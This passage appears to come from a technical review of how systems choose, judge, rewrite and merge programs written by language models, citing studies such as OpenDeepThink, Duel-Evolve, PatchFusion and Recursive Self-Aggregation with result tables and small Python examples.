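A judge can also run code itself. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges access to OpenAI's code interpreter, which could write and run tests for each answer and report a conclusion. They tested it on 310 hard APPS problems, each with a correct existing solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without the tool, judges picked the correct program in 26 to 42% of pairs. With it, accuracy rose from 31% to 71% for a judge based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 38% to 72% for one with a more detailed prompt.

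The improvement looks larger than it is because the 26% baseline is well below chance. Compared with a coin toss, the tool's advantage is about 22 points. A judge that scores 26% can tell the programs apart but usually picks the wrong one, so reversing all its verdicts would score 74%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured GPT-4's style, because GPT-4 wrote all the wrong programs and none of the correct ones.

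The tool also made verdicts worse on easy tasks. Judges based on GPT-4 models already picked the correct program in more than 97% of pairs from HumanEval, and adding the tool lowered agreement by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code added noise. For instance, a test with an incorrect expected output could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

### Where the inputs come from

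Any method that compares outputs depends on the inputs the programs are run on. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) kept the candidates fixed and changed only the source of the inputs. The system ran every program, grouped those with identical behaviour, and generally returned the shortest program from the largest group. The table gives the results for 142 problems from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, with programs written by Gemini 3 Flash.

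| Source of the inputs | Correct program chosen |
|---|---|
| A model lists kinds of input, then writes examples of each | 97.2% |
| A model writes the inputs directly | 95.8% |
| Random values of the right type | 89.4% |
| Only the examples in the task description | 86.6% |

For the median task, listing kinds of input first might produce "a list of even length" and "a list with repeated values", and the first would separate A from B. The rule for counting agreement mattered much less, as three rules gave results within 1.4 points of each other when they used the same inputs.

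HumanEval+ leaves little room for improvement, since taking Flash's first valid program solved 96.3% of the full set. The experiment is therefore better evidence that poor inputs can harm selection than that good inputs improve it.

Test inputs can also fall outside the task. All three median programs crash on an empty list, so a rule that discards any program that crashes would discard all of them. On HumanEval+, selecting programs with such a rule gave a correct one only 44 to 77% of the time, far less often than taking the first valid program. *Semantic Voting* avoids this by recording a crash as another kind of output.

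*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that model-written inputs can miss subtle differences between candidates, because the model predicts text and doesn't run the program. The paper's system, DiffCodeGen, uses a *fuzzer*, a program that generates many inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. DiffCodeGen runs all the candidates on these inputs, groups the candidates into two clusters by behaviour, and returns the most central program in the larger cluster. Selection requires no model calls, and on LiveCodeBench the whole process used about 4% as many input tokens as earlier methods.

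The weak result for random inputs in *Semantic Voting* doesn't contradict this, because those inputs were not chosen to reach new parts of the code. A different weakness of DiffCodeGen is that it favors the larger cluster, and a similar rule did no better than random order in the olympiad system GenCluster.

### Wrong programs that pass wrong tests

A model that writes a test can get the expected output wrong. Suppose it calculates the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 as 3 instead of 2.5. It may then write program A, which returns 3, and a test that expects 3. Program A passes, and the only correct program, B, fails. Because program A and the test contain the same error, the test result doesn't independently confirm that A is correct.

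Such errors were very common in older models. In *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that only 33 to 49% of the tests five models had written for HumanEval were semantically correct. The tests ran about 86% of the lines in the programs but only about 62% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. They would therefore miss many differences in how programs handle unusual cases.

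*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), a newer study, found that models' tests caught fewer faults when the models wrote them after faulty code. The study had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for three benchmarks. For each task, it kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests and left out any that failed more than half, so the remaining faults were hard to find. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

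*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found the same tendency in earlier models. On two collections of real software bugs, tests caught 13.5% of bugs when the prompt contained correct code and 7.1% when it contained incorrect code. The study also found signs that models were misled less by their own code than by code from other sources. Having faulty code in the prompt may therefore be a bigger problem than having written it, and a system can keep that code out of the prompt by having the model write tests in a separate conversation.

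Another remedy is to keep the inputs from model-written tests and discard the expected outputs. Liu and colleagues do this in a system called DS3. For each pair of programs i and j, it calculates p_ij, the share of inputs on which both run successfully and return the same output. It also gives each program a quality score s_j between 0 and 1, based on an automatic style checker and on how many paths the code contains. The final score of program i is

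score_i = Σ_j p_ij × s_j

where the sum includes the program itself, with p_ii = 1. A program does well if it behaves like many other programs that have good quality scores.

With 200 candidates per problem from GPT-3.5 Turbo, DS3 chose a correct program on 81.7% of HumanEval problems. CodeT, an earlier method that also uses expected outputs, reached 78.1%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo alone reached 68.4%. Nearly all of DS3's gain came from running the programs. Without the quality scores, it solved three fewer problems (79.9%). Selecting by quality scores alone did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo alone.

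Discarding the expected outputs removes wrong tests but not mistakes that many programs share. If all three median programs have a quality score of 1 and the two inputs are [9, 1, 5] and [1, 2, 3, 4], program A agrees with B on one input and with C on the other. A scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, while B and C each score 1.5, so DS3 would return A, which is wrong.

ExPairT-LLM and S∗ can avoid this outcome because a judge chooses between the outputs, but only if the judge knows the right answer. A model that thinks the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 3 will reject B here too. ExPairT-LLM has some protection because, when its judge compares outputs, it sees only the task, the inputs and the two sets of outputs, without the code. The results of Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that keeping faulty code out of the prompt would help, although they studied how models write tests rather than how they judge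 outputs.

### Limiting what a judge may overrule

A system can also count a judge's verdict only when there is evidence for it. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) call this evidence-locked selection and test it on mathematics and question answering.

For questions with source documents, the system starts with the most common answer in the pool. The judge can replace it with its preferred answer only if that answer appears word for word in the documents and the most common one doesn't. If neither appears, the system can use a newly written answer that does. Otherwise, the system keeps the most common answer. The judge can therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one only when the documents contain the wrong answer and not the correct one.

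The table's first two columns of results come from the main experiment, which used 500 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 300 questions that require facts from several documents (HotpotQA). The last column comes from 30 more HotpotQA questions, which Zhang and colleagues set aside until they had fixed the rule.

| Way of choosing | GSM8K | HotpotQA | 30 further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
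| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge alone | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Evidence-locked rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

On the 30 further questions, the rule replaced the most common answer eight times and never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The judge alone did worse than taking the first answer. But the gap between 10.0% and 26.7% is only five questions, and none of the three differences between the locked rule and the judge alone was statistically significant.

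The mathematics result also provides little evidence about limiting a judge, because the judge's preference plays no part in choosing the answer. The system returns a newly derived answer that has passed a consistency check, or the most common answer if the check yields nothing usable. Some of the improvement on HotpotQA may likewise come from the newly written answers, which accounted for four of the eight replacements on the 30 further questions.

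Zhang and colleagues did not test code. Their experiment used one small model to write answers, one small judge and one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). They call for a repeat with several seeds.

A code tournament could keep the program with the most common behaviour by default and replace it only if it fails an example from the task description. This would stop a judge from discarding a working program for its style. It would also keep a faulty program if the most common behaviour is wrong and the examples don't expose the fault.

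### What running the programs cannot settle

Some differences between programs never appear in their outputs. A program with clear names and one with meaningless names can return identical results on every input, but the second will be harder to change later. The survey by He and colleagues lists readability, consistent style and adherence to good practice among the qualities that software researchers ask judges to assess. Two sorting programs can also return the same lists while one takes far longer, and running them reveals this difference only if the system times them on large inputs.

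Some programs are hard to compare by running them. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen designed their system for functions that take an input and return a repeatable output, so it doesn't suit programs that change stored data without returning anything, or programs whose results vary from run to run. According to He et al., tests are also difficult to build for tasks such as training AI models and collecting data from websites.

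Running code can reveal an unstated requirement but can't show what that requirement should be. If a fourth median program returned 0 for an empty list, running it would show that it differs from A, B and C, which all crash. The task description doesn't mention empty lists, so neither behaviour is right or wrong until somebody says what the program is for. A judge that chooses between them is guessing, and the user may be the only person who knows which behaviour is needed.

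Systems that compare outputs mostly ignore these qualities when they pick from the winning cluster. ExPairT-LLM returns the first program, S∗ a random one, and *Semantic Voting* the shortest. A judge that reads code could make this last choice instead. If the inputs have separated the correct programs from the faulty ones, a bad verdict would select a less readable program, but still a correct one. The judge might still disagree with a developer, as judges often did in the study by Mittal and colleagues.

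## Does repeated judging and rewriting beat choosing once?

Repeated judging and rewriting probably beats choosing once on hard problems. When Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted 64 hard programming problems, three rounds of judging and rewriting raised the success rate of the chosen program from 23% to 50%. On easier problems, choosing once from the first pool did almost as well as the later rounds. The comparison on hard problems is uneven, however, because the repeated procedure made almost five times as many model calls, and the experiment never tested choosing once with that many calls.

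### How OpenDeepThink spends 285 calls

That result comes from OpenDeepThink, which Zhou and colleagues released in May 2026. One model writes, judges and rewrites every program, and the system never runs them. For each comparison, the judge returns a verdict and one sentence on the main strength or flaw of each program. Each round then keeps the top five of the 20 programs and adds rewritten versions of the top 15.

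The rewriting prompt contains the task, the program and the criticism the program received, sorted into wins, ties and losses. It allows the model to abandon the program's approach and start again. Zhou and colleagues noticed that without this permission the model tended to patch a broken strategy, but they did not test this in a controlled experiment.

Each comparison involves two programs, so giving 20 programs four opponents each takes 20 × 4 / 2 = 40 calls.

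| Step | Calls each time | Times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 20 programs | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Compare each program with 4 others | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Rewrite the top 15 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| Compare each final program with 10 others | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All steps | | | 285 |

Judging takes 220 of the 285 calls, and writing takes the other 65. The calls within a step can run at the same time, but the eight steps have to run in order. At about 200 seconds per call, the process takes about 27 minutes. Choosing once takes two steps, or about seven minutes.

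### Results by difficulty

The test used 192 competition problems, 73 from the contest site Codeforces and 119 from a national olympiad training programme whose tests are private. Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the first 20 programs were correct. Easy problems were solved more than 95% of the time, and hard ones 35% of the time or less. The table also lists the number of calls needed to reach each result.

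| Program returned | Easy (53) | Medium (75) | Hard (64) | All (192) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random program from the first pool | 100% | 76% | 11% | 61% | 1 |
| Chosen from the first pool | 100% | 95% | 23% | 72% | 60 |
| Chosen after one round of rewriting | 100% | 97% | 42% | 80% | 115 |
| Chosen after two rounds | 100% | 96% | 42% | 79% | 170 |
| Chosen after three rounds | 100% | 99% | 50% | 83% | 285 |
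| Oracle score of the first pool | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% | |

Nearly all the benefit of repetition was on hard problems, where the number solved rose from about 15 to 32. That is a gain of 27 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 39, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. On medium problems, the first ranking raised the success rate from 76% to 95%, and 225 more calls added 4 points, or three problems. On easy problems there was nothing to gain.

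Most of the gain came from the first round of rewriting, and the second added nothing. The third coincided with a switch from four comparisons per program to ten, so either change could have caused the final rise from 42% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues mainly credit the extra comparisons, but they did not rank the final pool with four comparisons or the first pool with ten, which would have separated the two effects. With four comparisons throughout, the gain from rewriting is 19 points, from 23% to 42%.

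The paper's headline result is a 405-point rise in Elo, the rating used for Codeforces contestants. This figure compares the final program with a random one from the first pool, so it includes the benefit of choosing once. On the 73 Codeforces problems, a random program was correct 80% of the time, the program chosen by the first ranking 92%, and the final program 96%. Choosing once, before any rewriting, therefore accounted for three quarters of the improvement in problems solved.

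### Controls with 300 calls

Zhou and colleagues ran two controls on the hard problems with slightly more calls than OpenDeepThink used. One was the pointwise ranking mentioned earlier, which used 14 votes on each program in the first pool and solved 26% of the problems.

The other control combined rewriting with pointwise judging. The model revised each of the 20 programs six times, given only the task and that program's latest version, and then voted on each final program eight times. This took 20 + 120 + 160 = 300 calls, and the control solved 41%.

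OpenDeepThink's 50% beats both controls, but its 42% after one round is arguably more impressive because it took only 115 calls. The one-point gap between that result and the stronger control means nothing by itself on 64 problems, but if further runs confirm the result, OpenDeepThink matches that control and uses well under half the calls.

In the self-refinement control, the model revised its programs for six rounds without comparing them. This raised pass@1 on the hard problems from 11% to 33%, close to the 36% in OpenDeepThink's final pool. The gain seems to conflict with the earlier finding that self-correction without outside feedback often makes answers worse. Possible reasons for the difference are that Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much newer model and that a program with a definite specification may be easier to check than other kinds of answer. OpenDeepThink used only 45 rewrites, compared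 with 120 for self-refinement, but it also made 120 comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining 9-point difference entirely to pairwise selection because the two final pools were almost equally good on average. That goes a little too far, since two pools with the same pass@1 can differ in how many problems have a correct program to select. If a third of the problems have only correct programs and the rest have none, no selector can exceed 33%, but if a third of the programs for every problem are correct, a perfect selector would reach 100%.

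They also report that OpenDeepThink solved 32 of the hard problems, while the control reliably solved only six. But these counts use different standards. OpenDeepThink gets credit whenever its top program is correct, while the control gets credit only if every program tied for first place is correct. The control's pick would solve about 26 of the problems on average.

Neither control answers the question in this section's title, because both judged programs one at a time. The missing experiment would use all 285 calls to write programs and judge them in pairs, with no rewriting. A smaller study in the same paper suggests how to divide the calls. Zhou and colleagues took ten hard problems, had the model write 40 programs for each and compare every pair, and then simulated tournaments of different sizes. With 120 calls, the best division was 20 programs with ten comparisons each, and the best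 number of programs grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.6. Extrapolating to 285 calls gives about 34 programs with 15 comparisons each. Such a tournament would choose from a larger pool, and with better information, than the one that scored 23%. It might close some of the gap to 50%, but nobody knows how much.

### Better candidates or better choices?

A chosen program succeeds more often either because the pool is better or because the judge picks better from it. The table shows these two effects separately for three models, each tested on a group of problems suited to its ability. The groups' difficulty labels are still based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results.

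| Model and problems | Random, first pool | Chosen, first pool | Random, final pool | Chosen, final pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hard | 11% | 23% | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 39% | 64% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 28% | 42% | 50% | 60% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Zhou and colleagues report a gain of 39 points, from 11% to 50%. They attribute 25 points to better candidates, since pass@1 rose from 11% to 36%, and 14 to selection from the final pool. But choosing once already gives 23%, so running more rounds adds 27 points. Better candidates account for 25 of those points and selection for only 2, because the judge's advantage over a random pick grew from 12 points to 14.

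With Gemini 3 Flash, the pool improved by 30 points but the chosen program by only 12, because the judge's choice beat a random pick by 25 points in the first pool and by only 7 in the last. Once most programs in a pool are correct, a random pick does nearly as well as a careful one, so part of the gain from rewriting replaces improvement that selection would have provided anyway. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro lie in between, with a net gain of 18 points.

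Even the pool's improvement comes partly from the judge's selections. Suppose that 3 of 20 programs are correct, that the judge ranks correct programs above wrong ones, and that rewriting never changes whether a program works. After one round, the pool has six correct programs, the original three and three rewrites of them. The next two rounds raise the count to 11 and then 16. Pass@1 rises from 15% to 80%, although the model hasn't repaired any faulty programs. A rise in pass@1 therefore doesn't show how many failures the model fixed. The self-refinement control is better evidence that Gemini can fix faulty programs, since it discarded nothing and made no extra copies of the better programs.

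This copying could explain why the final score on hard problems equals the oracle score of the first 20 programs, 50%. The rounds may have worked largely by copying correct programs until even an imperfect judge was very likely to pick one. When Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro started with no correct program, they almost never recovered. On 17 such problems, no later pool had more than 5% correct programs.

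Equal totals don't prove that the system solved the same problems, though. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) compared two methods directly by giving them the same five programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. One method chooses a program by pairwise tournament. The other, Verify-Repair-Reselect, first checks each program against a list of requirements and picks a winner. If the scores are low or too many checks are inconclusive, the model writes three more programs. Two of them are corrected versions of the programs ranked first and second, and the third tackles the problem in a different way. The method drops any new program that duplicates an earlier one, doesn't compile or fails a public test, then chooses again among the rest and the original winner.

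With Gemma 4 31B, the repair method solved 88.9% of the problems and the tournament 87.6%. With Qwen3-32B, the scores were 79.5% and 78.6%. On two sets of short Python tasks, the results ranged from 0.6 points worse to 1.3 points better.

Gemma's first pools contained no correct program for 117 problems, and the repair method solved 18 of these. It failed on another 18 problems whose pools already contained a correct program, so its total of 938 equals the oracle score, though the solved problems differ. Compared with the tournament, it gained the first 18 problems and lost four whose pools mixed correct and wrong programs, which gives its lead of 14. With Qwen, the repair method solved only 7 of the 215 problems whose first pools contained no correct program.

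Rewriting can produce correct programs where choosing once must fail, but in this experiment it seldom did, and a better program helped only when the model then selected it. The two methods also judged programs differently, so the losses may come from the judging rather than the repairs. Tomihari and Ichikawa did not give the two methods equal computation. With Gemma, the repair method took 109 seconds per problem, compared with 156 for the other method, but the two used different batching and caching.

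### What the critiques add

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the judge's criticism helps by having the model rewrite 500 programs once each. The programs were attempts at 64 olympiad problems; 194 were correct and 306 were wrong. A rescue is a rewrite that corrects a wrong program, and damage is a rewrite that breaks a correct one.

| Feedback given to the model | Rescued | Damaged | Net gain |
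|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 (15.7%) | 4 (2.1%) | 44 |
| Praise only | 52 (17.0%) | 7 (3.6%) | 45 |
| Criticism only | 68 (22.2%) | 15 (7.7%) | 53 |
| From 2 comparisons | 73 (23.9%) | 9 (4.6%) | 64 |
| From 3 comparisons | 69 (22.5%) | 7 (3.6%) | 62 |
| From 4 comparisons | 74 (24.2%) | 6 (3.1%) | 68 |
| From 5 comparisons | 68 (22.2%) | 8 (4.1%) | 60 |
| From all comparisons | 70 (22.9%) | 12 (6.2%) | 58 |

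Praise made almost no difference. Criticism rescued more programs but also damaged more, probably because a model told only about faults will change something even in a program that has none. Feedback from comparisons kept most of the extra rescues and avoided much of the damage. With four comparisons, the net gain was 68 programs, about 50% more than with no feedback. The paper describes this as nearly doubling the net rescue rate, but its counts don't support that.

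Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop at five comparisons to the model receiving more criticism than it can use in one rewrite. The weaker result with all comparisons fits that explanation. But the difference between four and five is eight programs out of 500, and three comparisons also did worse than two, so the drop may well be random variation. The experiment is stronger evidence that feedback helps than that four is the best number of comparisons.

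The damage rate is why the best programs are kept unchanged. With feedback from four comparisons, rewriting a whole pool would raise the share of correct programs only while that share is below 24.2 / (24.2 + 3.1), or about 89%. Above that, rewriting would break more programs than it repairs. The threshold is based on averages across all the problems in the experiment, and it would be lower for a problem whose faulty programs are hard to repair.

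Compared with no feedback, the critiques raised the rescue rate by about 26 percentage points on medium problems but by only about 4 on hard ones. One sentence about an overlooked case can be enough to fix a program that is nearly right, but not one that needs an algorithm the model hasn't thought of. In the main experiment, choosing once had already solved 95% of the medium problems, so the critiques had little room to improve the final result there. They probably explain only a small part of the gain on hard problems.

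### When the judge is unreliable

Outside programming, the same procedure made the chosen answers slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues applied it to 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test in many subjects, using 12 candidates and two rounds. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.3%.

| Subject | Questions | Chosen from first pool | Chosen after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34 | 56% | 61% |
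| Biology and medicine | 7 | 43% | 57% |
| Physics | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Computer science and AI | 15 | 67% | 64% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 8 | 75% | 50% |
| Other | 10 | 70% | 40% |

The samples are too small to establish the divide Zhou and colleagues see between subjects with plainly right or wrong answers and subjects that depend on judgement. The 25-point fall in the humanities amounts to two questions, the 17-point rise in physics to one, and the overall decline to three or four. Scores in computer science, the subject closest to the programming experiments, barely changed.

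The pattern is still plausible, because repetition lets a poor judge do more harm. Suppose 6 of 12 answers are right but the judge consistently ranks the wrong ones higher. The system discards three right answers, keeps three wrong ones, and also rewrites the top nine. If rewriting changes nothing, the next pool has three right answers and the one after that has none, so even a perfect final judge could not pick a right one. With a single choice, a bad verdict selects one wrong answer but leaves the others available to a better judge or a person.

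Rewriting can make this worse, because the model revises each answer to meet the judge's objections. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Dang and others on competition mathematics, which found that repeated refinement could settle on a confident wrong solution that the system's own grader could not reject. The same could happen with code in the largest-number example, where the judge prefers the longer, faulty program. The judge would criticize the correct three-line program for lacking input checks and helper functions, and the next pool would contain more programs like the faulty one.

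The exam results only partly fit this account. The most common answer became 3.1 points more accurate, but it should have become less accurate if the pools had lost their right answers overall. The candidates seem to have improved a little while the judge chose among them less well. For questions with short answers, a system could return the most common answer instead of the judge's choice. A coding system would first have to group the programs by their outputs.

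### Duel-Evolve's growing pool

OpenDeepThink replaces three quarters of its pool in every round, so a correct program that ranks outside the top quarter survives only as a rewrite. Duel-Evolve, from February 2026, adds new programs to the pool without replacing the old ones. Apart from the pruning described earlier, a program remains a candidate unless the pool passes its limit of 200.

The model that writes the programs also judges each pair in both orders, and the system discards both verdicts if they conflict. The system then picks several parent programs, mixing strong ones with recent ones whose quality is still uncertain. It gives the model these parents with their estimated scores and prompts it to write programs that improve on them. At the end, the system returns the program with the highest estimated strength.

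For its coding experiment, *Duel-Evolve* used Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 99 LiveCodeBench problems, 33 each of easy, medium and hard. Each round produced up to 40 programs, each with five parents. Many of the new programs were duplicates, up to half on some problems, so the researchers removed repeats automatically and raised the randomness of the model's output. After 200 rounds, the chosen program passed all the hidden tests on 37.4% of the problems. That is respectable for this model but far below what current frontier models achieve on LiveCodeBench.

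Each problem came with one to four public tests, and the prompts for both judging and writing included the results of running the programs on them. The instructions included a warning that a program can pass these tests and still fail the hidden ones. The experiment therefore measures pairwise judging with some help from test results, whereas OpenDeepThink's judge received only code.

Duel-Evolve beat two other iterative methods, Feedback Descent and GEPA, by more than 12 percentage points, or more than 11 according to its conference abstract. Feedback Descent keeps a single best program and repeatedly tries to beat it, while GEPA improves the prompt instead of the program. The most important comparison is with a baseline that chooses once. It takes a set of independent programs, compares them with the same pairwise method as Duel-Evolve, and returns the top one. This baseline did better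 than the other sampling methods and at least as well as GEPA, which in turn beat Feedback Descent. The advantage of repetition over choosing once is therefore no larger than the 12-point lead over GEPA.

The systems also did very different amounts of work. At 40 programs per round, 200 rounds can produce 8,000 programs for one problem, while Feedback Descent writes one program per round. The paper acknowledges that iterative methods require more computation than sampling a few answers, but it does not give the methods equal numbers of calls. The choose-once baseline also lacked a comparable budget, so the 37.4% isn't evidence that rewriting is a better use of computation than a larger initial pool.

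On code, Duel-Evolve overtook the other iterative methods by the fifth round. Its accuracy on easy and medium problems rose quickly at first and then more steadily. The trend is clearer on MathBench, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. There, a smaller Gemma model with 4 billion parameters wrote 12 candidates per round. Accuracy on 150 questions rose from 57% to 90% within ten rounds and reached 94% by round 64, with no further gain in the remaining 86 rounds. The strongest baseline stayed more than 20 points behind.

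These mathematics results are weak evidence about code. Each question has four possible answers, so a dozen attempts will often include the right one, and the system mainly has to select it. Thousands of attempts at a hard programming task may not include a single correct program. Still, the gain can't come from selection alone, because the choose-once baseline used the same judging method on MathBench and did only about as well as taking the most common answer. Seeing earlier attempts evidently helped the model reason better, or at least helped more of its attempts agree on the right answer.

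### Repeated search on a limited budget

Other experiments suggest that more rounds are not always better. Singh and colleagues compared their V1 tournament with recursive self-aggregation, a method that repeatedly combines groups of four programs into new ones and has no separate judge. V1 scored 76% on LiveCodeBench by choosing once after 48 comparisons. Recursive self-aggregation scored lower than that throughout its ten steps, which take about 160 calls in total. The share of problems with at least one correct program in the pool also fell at each step, so the method was losing correct programs.

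On the hardest of these problems, choosing once raised V1's success rate from 40.2% to 63.9%, a gain close to what three full rounds added to OpenDeepThink's first choice. The figures can't be compared directly, because the studies used different models and problems and V1's starting pool was much stronger. They do show how much a single selection with ample compute can achieve before any rewriting. The result also doesn't count against every repeated method, because recursive self-aggregation, unlike OpenDeepThink, doesn't protect its best programs from being rewritten.

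*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system with many components, with two simpler methods on nine open-ended mathematical problems, such as packing circles of the largest possible total radius into a square. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem to write programs that find good solutions. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The other simple method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, matched or beat it on six.

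Ordinary software scored the programs in these experiments, so the results don't show how well a model judges. They suggest that careful selection of parents, which is much of a tournament's purpose, may matter less than expected even when the scores are exact. The evidence is limited because the high cost allowed only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem.

When scores are noisy, a search can also select a program that scored well by luck. In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues studied programs that chain several model calls to solve mathematics problems. The search methods evaluated each program three times on a set of problems and kept the one with the best score. The winners' scores fell when the researchers evaluated them ten times, and the difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared. A simple majority vote, which did not come from any search, did better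 than all of the winners on new problems.

A judge tournament runs the same risk when a few verdicts decide which program leads. If 20 programs get four comparisons each, at least one will often win all four by luck. OpenDeepThink's last step guards against this by ranking the final programs on ten new comparisons each and ignoring earlier verdicts. This keeps earlier lucky wins out of the final ranking's data, but it doesn't remove errors that the judge would repeat.

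## When does merging programs beat picking the best one?

Merging beats picking when every candidate is wrong but their mistakes are in different places, because a new program can then combine the working parts of each. This happens on real code, but not often. On programming problems, repeated merging did better than repeatedly refining one program. In the one direct comparison, by Singh and colleagues, a pairwise tournament over the first pool did better than repeated merging. Merging also tends to lose correct programs that have little in common with the rest of the pool.

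### One merge that works and one that breaks

Suppose a program must average a list of exam scores in which `None` marks an absent student, and return 0 if nobody took the exam. Two candidates each miss one case.

```python
# Program A
def average(scores):
    present = [s for s in scores if s is not None]
    return sum(present) / len(present)

# Program B
def average(scores):
    if not scores:
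        return 0
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

Program A skips absent students but divides by zero when no scores are left. Program B returns 0 for an empty list but crashes on `[80, None]`, because it tries to add `None` to a number. Whichever program a judge picks, the user gets a faulty one. A merge can handle both cases:

```python
def average(scores):
    present = [s for s in scores if s is not None]
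    if not present:
        return 0
    return sum(present) / len(present)
```

B's check has to go below A's filter and test the filtered list. If it ran before the filter, `[None]` would pass because the list isn't empty, and the program would then divide by zero. Rewriting A from a critique could produce the same program without B, but only if the judge noticed the missing case.

Merging two working programs can also produce a broken one. In one example, the task is to add up prices in dollars and take 10% off orders above $100.

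```python
# Program C
def total(prices):
    amount = sum(round(p * 100) for p in prices)
    if amount > 10000:
        amount = amount * 0.9
    return amount / 100

# Program D
def total(prices):
    amount = sum(prices)
    if amount > 100:
        amount = amount * 0.9
    return amount
```

Program C counts in cents to avoid rounding errors, and D counts in dollars. A merge that takes C's first and last lines and D's simpler condition compares an amount in cents with a limit in dollars. Each line was correct in its original program, but the lines depend on a unit that isn't written in any of them. An order of $20 is 2,000 cents, so the merged program wrongly applies the discount and returns $18. It correctly returns $135 for an order of $150, so a test that used only large orders would miss the fault.

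Running the merged program alongside its two parents would expose this fault even if nobody supplied the expected output, because C and D both return $20. In the exam example, the merge differs from a parent only on lists where that parent crashes. A merge is therefore suspect when it contradicts an answer that both parents give, although it may have corrected a mistake they share.

### A repair built from six failed patches

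A bug in the web framework Django resembles the exam example. The code that opens a database shell started it with an empty set of environment variables instead of the user's own. The repair needs one edit where the code prepares the variables and another where it starts the shell. Six coding agents each submitted a patch, and all six failed. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that each edit appeared in three of the patches, and that a merged patch with both edits fixed the bug.

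PatchFusion merges patches by fixed rules, without using a model or test results. It first groups patches that change similar code and picks a representative of the strongest group. It then splits the patches into small edits and tries to rebuild the representative from edits that at least two patches share. It accepts the result only if it stays within limits on size and on which parts of the code it changes.

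The table compares merging with picking on bugs from Python projects (SWE-bench Verified, with candidates from six systems) and from projects in several languages (SWE-bench Multilingual, with candidates from seven).

| Collection | Best single system | PatchFusion, picking only | PatchFusion, with merging | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (500 bugs) | 396 | 421 | 426 | 443 |
| Multilingual (300 bugs) | 218 | 230 | 236 | 263 |

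Picking accounted for 25 of the 30 extra repairs in the first collection and 12 of the 18 in the second. Merging added the other 5 and 6, and Yang and colleagues saw no case in which it broke a repair that picking had found. In eight cases across the two collections, the final patch matched none of the submitted ones.

Requiring two patches to share an edit probably explains why merging is safe but gains little. The requirement excludes one agent's odd ideas, but it also excludes any necessary fix that only one agent found.

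### Recursive Self-Aggregation

A language model can merge more freely than a fixed rule. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, introduced a method that has one model merge its own solutions over and over:

1. The model writes N independent solutions to the task.
2. The system draws N random groups from this pool, each with K different solutions. One solution can appear in several groups or in none.
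3. For each group, the model reads the task and the K solutions and writes one improved solution. The N new solutions replace the old pool.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done them T times, then returns a random solution from the final pool.

There is no separate judge, so the model selects what to keep as it writes. Each solution includes reasoning as well as a program, so an attempt with a faulty program can still contribute a sound first step.

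Venkatraman and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 1,055 LiveCodeBench coding problems, with N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10.

| Method | Problems solved | Solutions written per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 49.6% | 1 |
| Random choice among answers the model approves | 50.9% | 160 |
| Refining one answer ten times | 51.4% | about 10 |
| Merging four answers once | 51.9% | 5 |
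| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 56.7% | about 160 |

One merge gained about 2 points over a single answer, and repeated merging gained 7. However, the selection method in the second row is a weak baseline for merging, because having the model approve or reject each answer separately works less well than the pairwise tournament that Singh and colleagues used.

The comparison with refinement is also uneven, because refinement wrote far fewer solutions. Varying K with the pool size fixed at 16 is a fairer test, since at K = 1 the model refines each solution without seeing another. Raising K to 2 gave the largest improvement, and raising it beyond 3 helped little on most tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest this may be because the model struggles to use very long prompts.

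A second solution helps because it raises the chance that the model sees a correct one. If 3 of 16 solutions are correct, a random one is correct 19% of the time. A random pair includes at least one correct solution 35% of the time, and a random group of four does so 61% of the time. The model still has to recognise the correct solution, or at least reuse the right parts of it.

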